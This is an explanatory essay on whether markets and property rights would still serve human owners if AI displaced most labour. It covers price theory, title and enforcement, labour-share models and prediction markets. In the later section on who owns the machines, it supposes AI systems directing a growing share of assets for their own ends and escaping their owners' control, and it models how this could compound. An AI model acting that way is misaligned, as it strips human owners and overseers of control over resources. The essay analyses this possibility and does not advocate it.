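# Markets and property rights if AI displaces most human labour

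## What markets need from property rights, and what AI might change

A market allocates scarce things among people who already own something, such as land, goods, money, shares or the capacity to work. Most people mainly sell their work. If AI systems did nearly all of that work more cheaply, people would have to live on whatever else they own, which they could do only as long as others respected their ownership. Some researchers in economics and AI governance worry that courts, police and governments protect human owners partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and voters, and that this protection might weaken once machines fill those roles.

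Markets could "still work" in two senses if AI displaced most human labour. They could continue to allocate resources, with prices directing steel and electricity to the buyers who bid most. They could also continue to serve human owners. The first does not guarantee the second, since a market can function well in a town where half of the inhabitants own nothing and buy nothing.

### How prices divide goods among owners

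*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) gives the standard account of market exchange, in which each person starts with a bundle of goods and may swap it for any other bundle of the same value. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and a distribution of goods such that everyone holds the best bundle she can afford and the total amount people want of each good equals the amount that exists. In one of the book's examples, one trader owns all of one good, a second trader owns all of another, and both like to spend half their wealth on each. With 100 units of each good, they trade one for one and both finish with 50 of each.

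Suppose instead that their tastes differ. Ada owns 100 sacks of grain and spends three quarters of her wealth on grain and the rest on fuel. Ben owns 100 cans of fuel and spends three quarters of his wealth on fuel and the rest on grain. If a sack costs two cans, Ada wants to keep 75 sacks and sell 25, but Ben can buy only 12.5. Half of Ada's offer goes unsold, so the price falls. At half a can per sack, Ben wants 50 sacks, twice what Ada offers, so the price rises. At one can per sack, he wants exactly the 25 she is selling, and neither of them had to know the other's tastes to reach that price.

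If Ben is given half of Ada's grain before trade begins, Ada's wealth is 50*p* and Ben's is 100 + 50*p*, where *p* is the price of a sack in cans of fuel. Together they spend ¾ × 50*p* + ¼ × (100 + 50*p*) = 50*p* + 25 on grain. This must equal the value of all the grain, 100*p*, so *p* is one half. The same method gives the price when Ben owns everything.

| Holdings before trade | Price of a sack, in cans | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
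|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: 100 grain. Ben: 100 fuel | 1 | 75 grain, 25 fuel | 25 grain, 75 fuel |
| Ada: 50 grain. Ben: 50 grain, 100 fuel | 1/2 | 37.5 grain, 6.25 fuel | 62.5 grain, 93.75 fuel |
| Ada: nothing. Ben: 100 grain, 100 fuel | 1/3 | nothing | 100 grain, 100 fuel |

Grain gets cheaper as Ada gets poorer because she wants it more than Ben does, and her wants affect the price only as far as she can pay. If they had the same tastes, moving wealth between them would have changed who got what but not the price. Two real traders would haggle. Osborne and Rubinstein note that the assumption of fixed prices suits a market with many people, each owning only a small share of the total. Ada and Ben are therefore better read as two large crowds.

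Every row of the table, including the bottom one, where Ada starves, is a competitive equilibrium. Every row is also efficient in the economist's sense, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this for any competitive equilibrium in which people care only about their own goods.

Armen Alchian, an economist who did much to found the study of property rights, argued in his entry on the subject for the online library Econlib that private decisions rest on public valuation, because an owner who ignores the highest bidder gives up that bidder's money. This is right, but it overlooks that the public here includes only people with something to bid. Demsetz (1967) argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that if bargaining costs nothing and people may trade their rights, society produces the same efficient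 mix of goods whoever holds the rights at the start. He added in a parenthesis that the mix may differ if a different distribution of wealth changes what people demand. On his reasoning, even a firm with legal title to slaves would take the cost of slavery into account, provided that the slaves could offer to buy their freedom. He acknowledged that wealth would be distributed differently than under a law that made everyone free, but for the slaves that difference is most of what matters.

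Markets therefore need rather little in order to allocate resources. A July 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Human Progress, lists property rights, prices, and profit and loss. It opposes several proposals to let AI plan the economy, arguing that real prices come only from bidding among owners who bear the losses from their own mistakes. Even if that is correct, nothing on the list requires the owners to be human.

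### Title, control and enforcement

A property right is an enforced claim to use a thing, take its income, exclude others from it and sell it. Property rights concern what other people will let an owner do, so Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has no use for them. As Demsetz put it, an owner expects the community to stop others from interfering. Enforcement is whatever makes others respect the claim, such as courts, police, registries, custom or fear of retaliation.

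These claims form a bundle that people can split. In Alchian's example, the owner of a flat decides who lives there, collects the rent, and may sell any part of those rights at whatever price a buyer will pay. A rent ceiling limits what the owner can charge but leaves ownership of the flat unchanged. Demsetz found an older case in the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on early eighteenth-century hunters around Quebec, who marked beaver lodges as their own. A starving man could kill and eat another's beaver, but he had to leave the fur and the tail, so the owner still had the fur to sell to traders.

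Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, define an economic property right as a person's ability, in expected terms, to exercise a choice over a thing, and a legal property right as the person's authority under the law to do so. Because the economic right is defined in expected terms, it weakens as interference by a thief, an official or a hungry deer becomes more likely. Legal title usually strengthens the economic right, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A thief, for example, controls goods to which he has no title. Squatters hold land less securely than legal owners do because, according to Barzel and Allen, they can expect less help from police and courts, so the difference comes mainly from enforcement rather than the title document.

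Hodgson, an economist who studies institutions, objects that Alchian, Barzel and others describe possession, meaning control of a resource, and neglect the legally sanctioned right that makes it property. Cole and Grossman, in *The Meaning of Property Rights*, complain that economists have no agreed definition. The dispute is partly about words, but AI makes it matter in practice. Software might run a fund so completely that its human owner could no longer redirect or stop it. She would have lost the fund if ownership means control, but if it means legal right, she would still own it and would only have lost the use of it. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so it is clearer to ask separately who holds title, who has control, and who would enforce a claim if the title holder did not have control.

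Much of modern title exists physically as a record in somebody's files. HM Land Registry (2026), the British government department that records who owns land in England and Wales, keeps more than 27 million titles covering over 90% of the land area. It estimates the value of all land and property there at nearly £9 trillion, more than half of the nation's wealth. According to the *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002), registration itself makes someone the legal owner, even if they got onto the register through a forged transfer. Colby, in *Land registration in retrospect*, points out that courts can correct the register, but the victim of the forgery then depends on a judge who will hear the case and on officials who will carry out the order.

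Shares are further removed from anything an owner could hold. *Issuer Services*, a guide from DTCC, the company at the centre of American securities settlement, describes how shares are created, held and transferred. DTCC's depository creates a new share electronically on its own books, with its nominee, Cede & Co., as the registered holder. The depository records how many shares each bank and broker holds, and each broker records which customers they belong to. Dividends and transfers also pass through the depository as changes to the entries. The investor ends up with a line in her broker's records, which is worth money because the broker, the depository and the company act on such lines, and because a court might punish them if they stopped.

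### What economic models leave out

Economists know all this but mostly set it aside, for good reasons. They can explain the price of grain without a theory of policing. Demsetz observed that economists usually take the bundle of rights "as a datum" and explain prices and quantities. Osborne and Rubinstein assume that others recognise and protect ownership in their exchange economy, and they write of the goods people start with, "we do not ask where they come from."

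*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) removes the assumption of ownership from the textbook economy. It keeps the same goods and tastes but ranks people by strength, and a stronger person can take anything that a weaker one has. A distribution is an equilibrium if nobody both wants and is able to take more from someone weaker. One way to find an equilibrium is to have the strongest person choose the bundle she likes best, then have the next strongest choose from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Under standard assumptions, an equilibrium exists and is efficient, just as in the market.

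They make the parallel closer with an example in which a chief owns some houses and wants only gold, while merchants own gold and want only houses. In the market, the merchant with the most gold gets his favourite house, the second richest gets his favourite among the rest, and so on. If strength replaces gold and the chief is the weakest of all, the same rule allocates the houses. Both outcomes are efficient, so efficiency alone can't distinguish a world of secure property from a world of seizure. The result depends on the assumption that each person can consume only a limited amount. Without that limit, they acknowledge, the strongest would take everything, so the weak get only what the strong don't want.

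Piccione and Rubinstein leave out the resources needed to seize goods, just as the standard model leaves out those needed to protect them. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, Houba and Luttens (2025) combine the two approaches by letting a stronger party threaten a weaker one before they trade. They conclude that outright seizure is rarely the right starting point for modelling trade, but they still take as given who is stronger. A model that starts from secure holdings can show what follows from them, but it provides no evidence that they will stay secure. Whether they will is half of the question about an AI economy, and a forecast that starts from secure holdings assumes the answer.

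Demsetz argued that new property rights emerge when new techniques or new markets make them worth the cost of setting up and policing. His main example was the fur trade, which raised the value of forest animals and therefore the gain from keeping other hunters out. Families on the Labrador Peninsula came to hold hunting grounds and to retaliate against trespassers. He thought a rigorous test of the theory would need much more evidence. If he was right, a technology as large as AI should alter property rights. The theory predicts that these rights will suit the new costs and benefits, but not that today's holders will be the ones to hold them.

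### Full automation, and three relations of AI to property

Full automation of labour means that machines can do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people. Some people might still earn wages, for instance where customers insist on a human being. Full automation does not require superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every task, because a machine can undercut a worker without being more intelligent. The definition also leaves open who owns the machines, which matters a great deal once the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has shrunk.

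An AI system can relate to property in three ways. First, it can be an asset that a person or company owns, like a tractor or a patent. Its earnings then go to the owner, so in the market of Ada and Ben it makes one of them richer. The income still ends up with a human, however unequal the result.

An AI system can also manage assets for an owner, buying, selling and investing in her name. This separates control from title, as firms have long done. Alchian, in his Econlib entry, describes shareholders who leave decisions about a company's resources to managers but keep a share of its value and the freedom to sell. This works for the owner as long as she can judge the results and either dismiss the manager or sell. Judging the results and acting on them could both become harder if the manager works faster than she can follow and her only advisers are similar AI systems.

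An AI system can also be the owner itself, holding claims that others respect. A legislature could grant it ownership, or it could become an owner in Barzel and Allen's sense without any law, if it had effective control of money or machines and nobody was able or willing to take them back. It would enter the market as a new Ben, with wants and holdings of its own. If it wanted fuel more than grain, fuel would become more expensive for everyone else. The income from its property would no longer go to a person.

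People disagree about whether markets would still allocate resources and whether they would still serve human owners. The first dispute is partly about whether prices are more than pooled opinion, which a sufficiently capable machine might supply without a market. On the second, some argue that humans' property claims would weaken gradually as states and firms stopped needing people who can strike, vote or withhold taxes. Others expect these claims to survive because those who hold power, including AI systems, would have property of their own to lose if the rules broke down. One proposal is to let AI systems own property so that they share an interest in keeping those rules.

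## Whether markets work when few people earn wages

The simplest worry about full automation is that firms would run out of customers, because most customers pay with wages. *Robots Are Us* (2017) models an economy in which smart machines can, under certain conditions, erode the customer base for what they produce. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a viral essay by the analyst James Van Geelen and the entrepreneur Alap Shah, presents a more popular version of this worry. It imagines white-collar workers losing their jobs while the owners of computing power grow rich, a result it calls "Ghost GDP" (described in Brady 2026, *Fortune*).

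Lower wages don't reduce total income by themselves, because whatever a buyer pays for a good becomes somebody's income. For example, an economy of 100 people might make and sell 100 units of goods a year. Ten people own all the land, buildings and machines, and receive 40 units as profit, rent and interest. The other ninety own nothing and earn 60 units in wages. Machines then replace most of the workers. Output stays at 100 (it would probably rise, but this keeps the sums simple). Wages fall to 5, shared by the ten workers who still have jobs, and the owners receive 95.

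Suppose workers spend half their income on food, while owners spend a tenth of theirs on food and the rest on other things, including new machines.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 5 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 95 |
| Spending on food | 34 | 12 |
| Spending on everything else | 66 | 88 |
| People with no income | 0 | 80 |

Total spending is 100 in both columns. Food producers lose about two thirds of their sales, and the makers of yachts and robots gain a third. Once prices and production have adjusted, everything on sale is sold. Eighty people have no money to spend, like Ada when she owned nothing, so their hunger has no effect on the price of bread.

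### When owners do not spend

The table assumes that owners spend or invest everything they receive. If they tried to hold money instead, firms would not sell their output at the prices they expected. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) builds a model around this possibility in which people consume a larger share of wages than of income from capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets). If they consume 80% of wages and 20% of capital income, consumption in the economy above falls from 56 units to 23. Investment and government spending would have to rise from 44 to 77 to fill the gap.

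They might not rise in time. In Chen's model, weak sales reduce profits, and firms respond by automating faster, which cuts wages again. Whether this spiral dies out depends on how quickly AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how quickly new kinds of work appear. Debt could make the spiral worse. Chen points out that lenders priced $13 trillion of American mortgages on the assumption that white-collar incomes would remain stable. He calls his paper a stress test, not a forecast, and the danger he describes arises mainly if the transition is fast.

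*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep automating even if they foresee that layoffs will reduce demand for their products. In its model, *N* identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Replacing a worker saves a firm *s*, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI, but reduces spending on the industry's products by *ℓ*. That loss is split equally among the firms, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only *ℓ/N*. Each firm therefore automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *k* measures how fast the cost of fitting AI into the work rises as the firm automates more. If the firms could make a binding agreement, each would automate a smaller fraction, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

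With the paper's illustrative values, a firm that replaces a worker paid 100 saves 70, and the industry loses 35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that replaced the worker bears only 3.5 of that loss. The ten firms automate almost twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Better AI makes this over-automation worse, because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, and those gains cancel out when they all automate.

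This is a good argument that firms may automate too much, but it does not show that markets stop. In the model, prices fall until firms sell everything they make. The baseline also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, so income that moves from workers to owners no longer adds to its sales. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption later in the paper, the excess automation shrinks as owners spend more of their profits in the industry, but it disappears only if they spend all of them there. With ten firms and the values above, it would fall by only about a tenth if owners spent half of their profits there. Whether an industry loses sales overall is a separate question that depends on what it sells, since a baker would probably lose sales while a rocket maker might gain many.

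Workers also supply some of the savings that pay for new machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from physical capital and "artificial labour" cover the whole cost of continued automation. Artificial labour is AI that does work but that people can own and accumulate like machines. Suppose continuing to automate costs 25 units a year and owners save half their income. If owners receive 40, they save 20, and workers must supply the other 5. If owners receive 95, they save 47.5 and need no savings from workers. Edhan and Hellman find that a shift of income towards owners can bring breakaway closer even if the latest round of automation slightly reduces total output.

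Demand could therefore fail for some years and do a lot of damage without permanently stopping markets from working. Chen estimates that the top fifth of American earners already account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending. Most of them earn salaries, so they would not be safe from automation, but firms can clearly organise around what a minority wants.

### Why the labour share falls in most models

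In most formal models of full automation, wages end up even lower than 5 out of 100. Restrepo (2025) gives one of the clearest such models in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, from work that an economy can keep growing without. Producing energy and moving goods are bottleneck work, while crafts and hospitality are not. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, so the economy can keep growing without human labour, even if some people still work.

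Once that happens, output is roughly proportional to the total supply of compute plus the compute that human workers save. A person's wage cannot exceed the value of the compute needed to do her job, so the labour share cannot exceed

human compute / (machine compute + human compute).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the top of that range, ten billion people would supply 10²⁸. If machines supplied 10³⁰, the labour share could be at most about 1%. The world's computers can now perform about 10²¹, but Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴, at which the human share would be negligible.

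Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. If output grew from 100 to 100,000 while total wages doubled from 60 to 120, the labour share would fall from 60% to 0.12%, although every worker could buy twice as much. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before, but that workers would have almost no part in further growth and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the compute.

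### Goods that need a person

The main objection to these models is that people sometimes want a human being to provide a service, however well a machine could do it. The economist Philip Trammell gives a careful version in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he ends up doubting it. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods that a person consumes and *L* the quantity of human performances, and let her satisfaction be

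*u* = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>).

Machines alone can bring her close to 10, while human performances can never add more than 1. Performances can still take most of her spending, because each extra machine-made good is worth less to her than the last. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10*e*<sup>−*K*</sup> for machine-made goods and *e*<sup>−*L*</sup> for performances. If *L* stays at 1, performances take about 9% of her spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10, at which point another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to her.

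Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer American households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what customers pay for. He attributes this partly to the desire for status and exclusivity. If these preferences were strong enough, people could still earn high wages under full automation by singing, cooking and playing football for one another.

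Trammell doubts that human performances would be the only scarce thing left to buy, since there would still be natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented inventions. People buy some things, such as weapons and lawyers, mainly to have more of them than their opponents, so they may never have enough. Some people might always want more capital for philanthropy or to extend their lives. The rich could also compete for status by owning companies instead of hiring entourages.

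People's limited time also reduces demand for human services. A person can attend only one performance at a time and eat only so many meals. If a machine-made alternative became much better in every respect except that no human had made it, she might decline the human version even if it were free. Trammell points out that most people would not return to riding slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free.

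Trammell's historical argument rests on new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all of their income on songs. A thousand years later, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%, because people found other things to buy, such as cars and telephones. Hubmer's data are consistent with this, since the American labour share fell even as richer households favoured labour-intensive goods. Trammell expects capable machines to invent still more goods that compete with those that humans provide.

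The historical evidence is weaker than it looks because human work went into most of those cars and telephones. Nobody has yet observed how people spend when being human is the only thing that distinguishes a worker from a machine. Trammell concedes that human identity may be special, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch better computers. But most of the wages might go to a few stars such as Lionel Messi and Magnus Carlsen, in which case even a labour share of 60% would do little for most people.

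### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Economists have another reason to expect that people would keep their jobs. Under comparative advantage, a producer can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything, because the producer's own time is limited. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. Reports sell for $10 each. If there is only one AI, each meal it cooks means one fewer report for its owner to sell. A person who cooks five meals in an hour therefore frees enough of the AI's time to write five more reports, and the owner would gain by paying her anything up to $50 an hour.

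The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replies that this depends on the AI's time being scarce. If the owner can start another copy, producing a meal no longer means giving up a report, only paying to run the extra copy. Suppose chips and electricity for another copy cost $2 an hour. Anyone can then produce 100 meals or 100 reports for $2, so competition drives the price of each down to two cents, and a person who cooks five meals an hour earns ten cents. Comparative advantage still holds in that cooking is the best use of her time, but instructing and insuring her might cost an employer more than her work is worth.

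Restrepo reaches a similar result by treating AI as a very large country that trades with a small one. A large enough country makes both goods itself, and its costs set their prices. He is more hopeful about wages because compute is never free in his model, so a worker whose labour saves a lot of it can earn a lot. Kulveit expects the price of human work to fall much further. They disagree mostly about how much compute it would take to replace a person, and how much that compute could earn in other uses.

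A wage of ten cents an hour would also be less bad than it sounds if everything became cheap. In this example, an hour's wage still buys the labour in five meals, the same number a person could have cooked herself in that time. But a meal also takes land and energy, and their prices might not fall with the price of cooking.

### How people could be priced out without theft

Income from owning something in limited supply, such as a building plot, is called scarcity rent. It seems natural that automation would raise such rents, since people would spend less on cheap goods and use what they saved to bid for land. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this happens only under a certain condition. In his model, people consume an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a third good that also serves as money. Total rent on the fixed good is

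rent = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*),

where *M* is the total stock of the money good, *qX* is the amount spent on the automated good, and *β* and *γ* measure how much people value the fixed good and the money good.

If *β* and *γ* are equal and *M* is 100, land earns 40 in rent when people spend 60 on automated goods. If automation makes those goods so cheap that people spend only 20 on them, the rent doubles to 80. But if lower prices lead people to buy so much more that spending rises to 70, the rent falls to 30. The rent therefore depends on total spending on automated goods, not on their price. Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations and drafting, and his numerical tests use invented data, so the paper clarifies the logic but does not predict actual rents.

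In his model, if people value the fixed good as much as the money good, each person's share of the fixed good is the average of her share of all purchasing power (before any rent on the fixed good) and her share of the fixed good's ownership. A tenant with 1% of purchasing power and no land gets the use of 0.5% of the land. Suppose she earns as much as before, but the owners of AI become so rich that her share of purchasing power falls to 0.01%. She then gets the use of 0.005% of the land, a hundredth of what she had. If she needs more than that for food and shelter, she cannot survive, even though everyone's property rights, including hers, have been enforced.

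A neighbour who started with the same purchasing power but owned 1% of the land would do much better. The share she used would fall from 1% to about 0.505%, and only because she would choose to let part of her land at the higher rent. In this model, owning a plot protects a person from high rents in a way that a wage cannot. The same reasoning applies to electricity, since households may have to compete with data centres to buy it. For compute, the result depends on the technology. Song finds that a fixed stock of chips can lose almost all of its rent as each chip does more, while a hard limit on what the chips can produce keeps the rent high.

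None of this seems imminent for land. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income and see few signs that this share is rising. They note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the share to approach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it could stay low for a long time.

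### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, focus on what happens to inequality once capital earns nearly all income. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Like most economists, they think he was wrong about the past. Someone who accumulates hammers soon has more than there are hands to use them, so the return on hammers falls and wages rise. But after full automation, robots could use the hammers too, so the rich could keep accumulating machines without driving down their returns or raising anyone's wages.

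The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

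They expect the real outcome to be more unequal than that. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50%. An ordinary house doesn't help produce robots. Company shares do much better under automation, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest 50% own 1%. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private, so small investors can't buy into them. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. Since the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, it could keep rising.

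They argue that in the long run nearly everything would belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, and took the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth. People with no capital could no longer work their way up, and poor countries could no longer catch up by using their cheap labour. They think only a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries, could prevent this.

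In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls it basic math. He objects to the premises, several of which Trammell and Patel leave unstated. They have to assume that humans survive and thrive as machines rapidly multiply, remain the main owners of capital, and keep making sensible investment decisions when AI systems far surpass them. They also have to assume that others will respect private property claims indefinitely and whatever their size, even if someone claims a galaxy, and that a human government can still collect the tax.

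Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what follows if AI brings about the world Piketty described, so showing that one of the conditions might fail does not refute them. But Mowshowitz is right that their conclusions depend mostly on these conditions. Their essay describes how humans would divide capital among themselves, provided that humans still own it. He finds it odd that they expect charitable trusts to grow rich by reinvesting for centuries, yet do not consider that AI systems might do the same for themselves.

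AI systems that start with a small share of all assets could direct half of them within decades. For example, this would happen in about 46 years if AI systems began by directing 1% of all assets for their own ends, whether or not they legally owned them, and these assets grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest. With continuous growth, the ratio of AI-directed assets to all others after *t* years is (1/99)*e*<sup>0.1*t*</sup>, which reaches 1 when *t* = ln(99)/0.1 ≈ 46.

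| Years | Share of assets that AI directs for its own ends |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 23 | 9% |
| 46 | 50% |
| 69 | 91% |
| 92 | 99% |

A gap of 2 percentage points would lengthen the 46 years to about 230, and a gap of 20 would shorten them to 23. Human owners would not necessarily lose anything in absolute terms. If their assets grew by 3% a year, they would be about four times as rich after 46 years, when they would hold half of the total. They would be in the position of Song's tenant only for things whose supply could not grow as fast as the AI-directed assets.

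The gap could arise even if humans and AI systems invested equally well. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget would eventually get equally good AI advice, which might raise human returns to the same level. But humans also have to live on their returns. If everyone earned 13% and human owners spent 10 points of it on food, houses and holidays, while AI systems reinvested everything, the table would look the same. Taxes on AI-directed assets would slow the gap's growth, and owners who kept effective control of their AI systems could prevent it from opening.

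People without wages could live well if they owned enough and kept pace with other owners, or if others chose to support them. Markets would still clear in any of these cases, so the welfare of people without wages would depend on who owns the assets and whether their claims hold.

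## Whether market prices are only pooled opinion

The view that prices are only pooled opinion fits best in markets where people trade on guesses about the future. If a price were only the average of what people think, a good survey could replace it, and a better-informed AI system could replace the survey. Resources could then go where people wanted them without anyone owning anything.

### Markets that resemble opinion polls

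Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* that hardly anyone can say what a railway or a copper mine will earn in ten years, so investors treat today's valuation as correct and try to foresee how it will change. In his example, it makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you think is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months. He compared professional investors to people entering a newspaper competition to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, where the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice. Entrants have to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be" rather than follow their own taste. He also argued that share prices steer real investment, because a firm has no reason to build a factory if buying a similar one on the stock exchange would cost less.

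Prediction markets look even more like polls. They sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. When a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 70 cents, *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted that most traders and researchers would read the price as a 70% "market probability" that he would win. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), Wolfers and Zitzewitz defend their earlier assertion that "markets aggregate opinions".

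Keynes did not think all investment worked like his newspaper competition. He distinguished speculation (forecasting the psychology of the market) from enterprise (forecasting what an asset will earn over its whole life), and said speculation by no means always predominates. He added that an investor who ignores the crowd needs more money than others to stay safe and cannot risk borrowing much. So even in his account, an opinion moves the price only if somebody can afford to act on it.

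### How wealth weights opinions

Suppose two people bet on whether a bridge will open on time. Olga thinks the probability is 0.8 and has $90 in cash. Sam thinks it is 0.3 and has $10. They have no other wealth, and they don't care about the bridge apart from the bet. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% gain matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that someone with wealth *y* and belief *q*, facing a price *p*, will then buy

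*y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases equal sales only when *p* is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth:

*p* = (90 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.75.

At that price Olga wants to buy 24 contracts and Sam wants to sell 24. Like Ada and Ben, each stands for a large crowd. If they swapped wealth but kept their beliefs, the price would fall to 0.35.

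| Olga's cash (belief 0.8) | Sam's cash (belief 0.3) | Market price | Plain poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| $90 | $10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| $50 | $50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| $10 | $90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The market price matches the poll only when both people have the same amount of money. In the top row, Sam's opinion has no effect on the price, just as Ada's hunger had no effect once she owned nothing.

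The bet also changes how much each opinion will count later. Olga starts with $90 and Sam with $10, and she pays him $18 for her 24 contracts. If the bridge opens on time, she ends up with $96 and he has $4, so a second bet between them with the same beliefs would trade at 0.78. If it opens late, she has $72 and he has $28, and the second bet would trade at 0.66. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a wealth-weighted average may predict better than a plain one if people who judge well grow richer over time. A poll doesn't adjust its weights this way, but the adjustment helps only if people got their money by being right about similar things. If Olga inherited her $90, she has nine times Sam's influence on the price even though her wealth is no evidence of better judgment.

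### When a price matches the average belief

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005) showed that prices can be only loosely related to traders' opinions. Manski assumed that traders care only about their expected winnings, so they each bet their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. Suppose there are 100 such traders with $100 each, and 70 of them think the event has a probability above 0.70. At a price of 70 cents, their $7,000 buys 10,000 contracts. The other 30 traders spend $3,000 on 10,000 contracts that pay out if the event does not happen, at 30 cents each. The number of contracts on each side is equal, so 70 cents is the equilibrium price.

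The average belief could still be almost anything between 0.49 and 0.91. It is close to 0.49 if the 70 optimists are barely above 0.70 and the other 30 are nearly certain that the event won't happen. It is close to 0.91 if the 70 are nearly certain that it will and the 30 are just below 0.70. For any price *p*, the limits are *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². If Olga and Sam bet in this way, the price would equal the richer person's belief, which is 0.80 when Olga is richer and 0.30 when Sam is.

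Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that Manski chose the worst case, because few people bet everything they have on a small difference of opinion. If traders have logarithmic utility and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals their average belief. Under other attitudes to risk, when beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the average, though the gap grew as people disagreed more and as the price approached 0 or 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prediction market prices for American football games with the probabilities that players gave in a free contest, which averaged 1,320 players per game. The prices were generally close to the players' average belief.

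Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), answering an earlier version of Manski's paper, objected that he had refuted something nobody claimed. Advocates of prediction markets hold that the price is a good forecast, and a price could forecast well without being the average of traders' beliefs. This is a fair defence of prediction markets, but it means dropping the idea that their prices are just pooled opinion.

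Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that in the 2003 football contest, two mock entries that copied market prices as their probabilities placed seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. One copied a real-money market and the other a play-money market, and a separate comparison based on the same contest found that the two kinds of market predicted about equally well. Forecasting markets may therefore not need private wealth, as long as people care about some kind of score they can lose.

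### What a price records outside a betting market

A price records how much of one thing owners will give up for a little more of another, which depends on their hunger and wealth as well as their opinions. A buyer who expects a bad harvest will pay more for grain today. But grain also became cheaper as Ben's holdings grew, even though he and Ada agreed on every fact. Unlike grain, which people buy to eat, a bet has no use except to pay out, so only beliefs about the event give people a reason to buy or sell it.

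An opinion can also be strong and widely held without affecting any price. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises gave the example of an engineer working out whether a waterworks would be profitable. The engineer will leave out the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, even if everyone in the valley loves the waterfall, unless the loss reduces income from tourists. Mises thought people should consider such things separately, because money prices cannot account for them.

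A survey could cover the waterfall, which is an advantage, but it would be a poor way to divide up grain. If the answers decided who got the grain, Ada and Ben would each do best to claim a desperate need. Buying a sack is a more reliable sign of need because the buyer has to give up fuel to get it, but it also depends on how much fuel she has.

People may not know what they would pay for something until they have to choose. In *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay published by Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling asks what you would pay for a can of sparkling water. Most people couldn't say until they were at an airport, choosing between a can for $1.99 and free water from the fountain. Kiesling concludes that even sophisticated AI cannot replace people making choices in markets. That seems too strong as a claim about prediction, since a shop with millions of sales records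 might guess what a thirsty traveller will pay better than the traveller could. But those records would still come from people choosing how to spend their own money.

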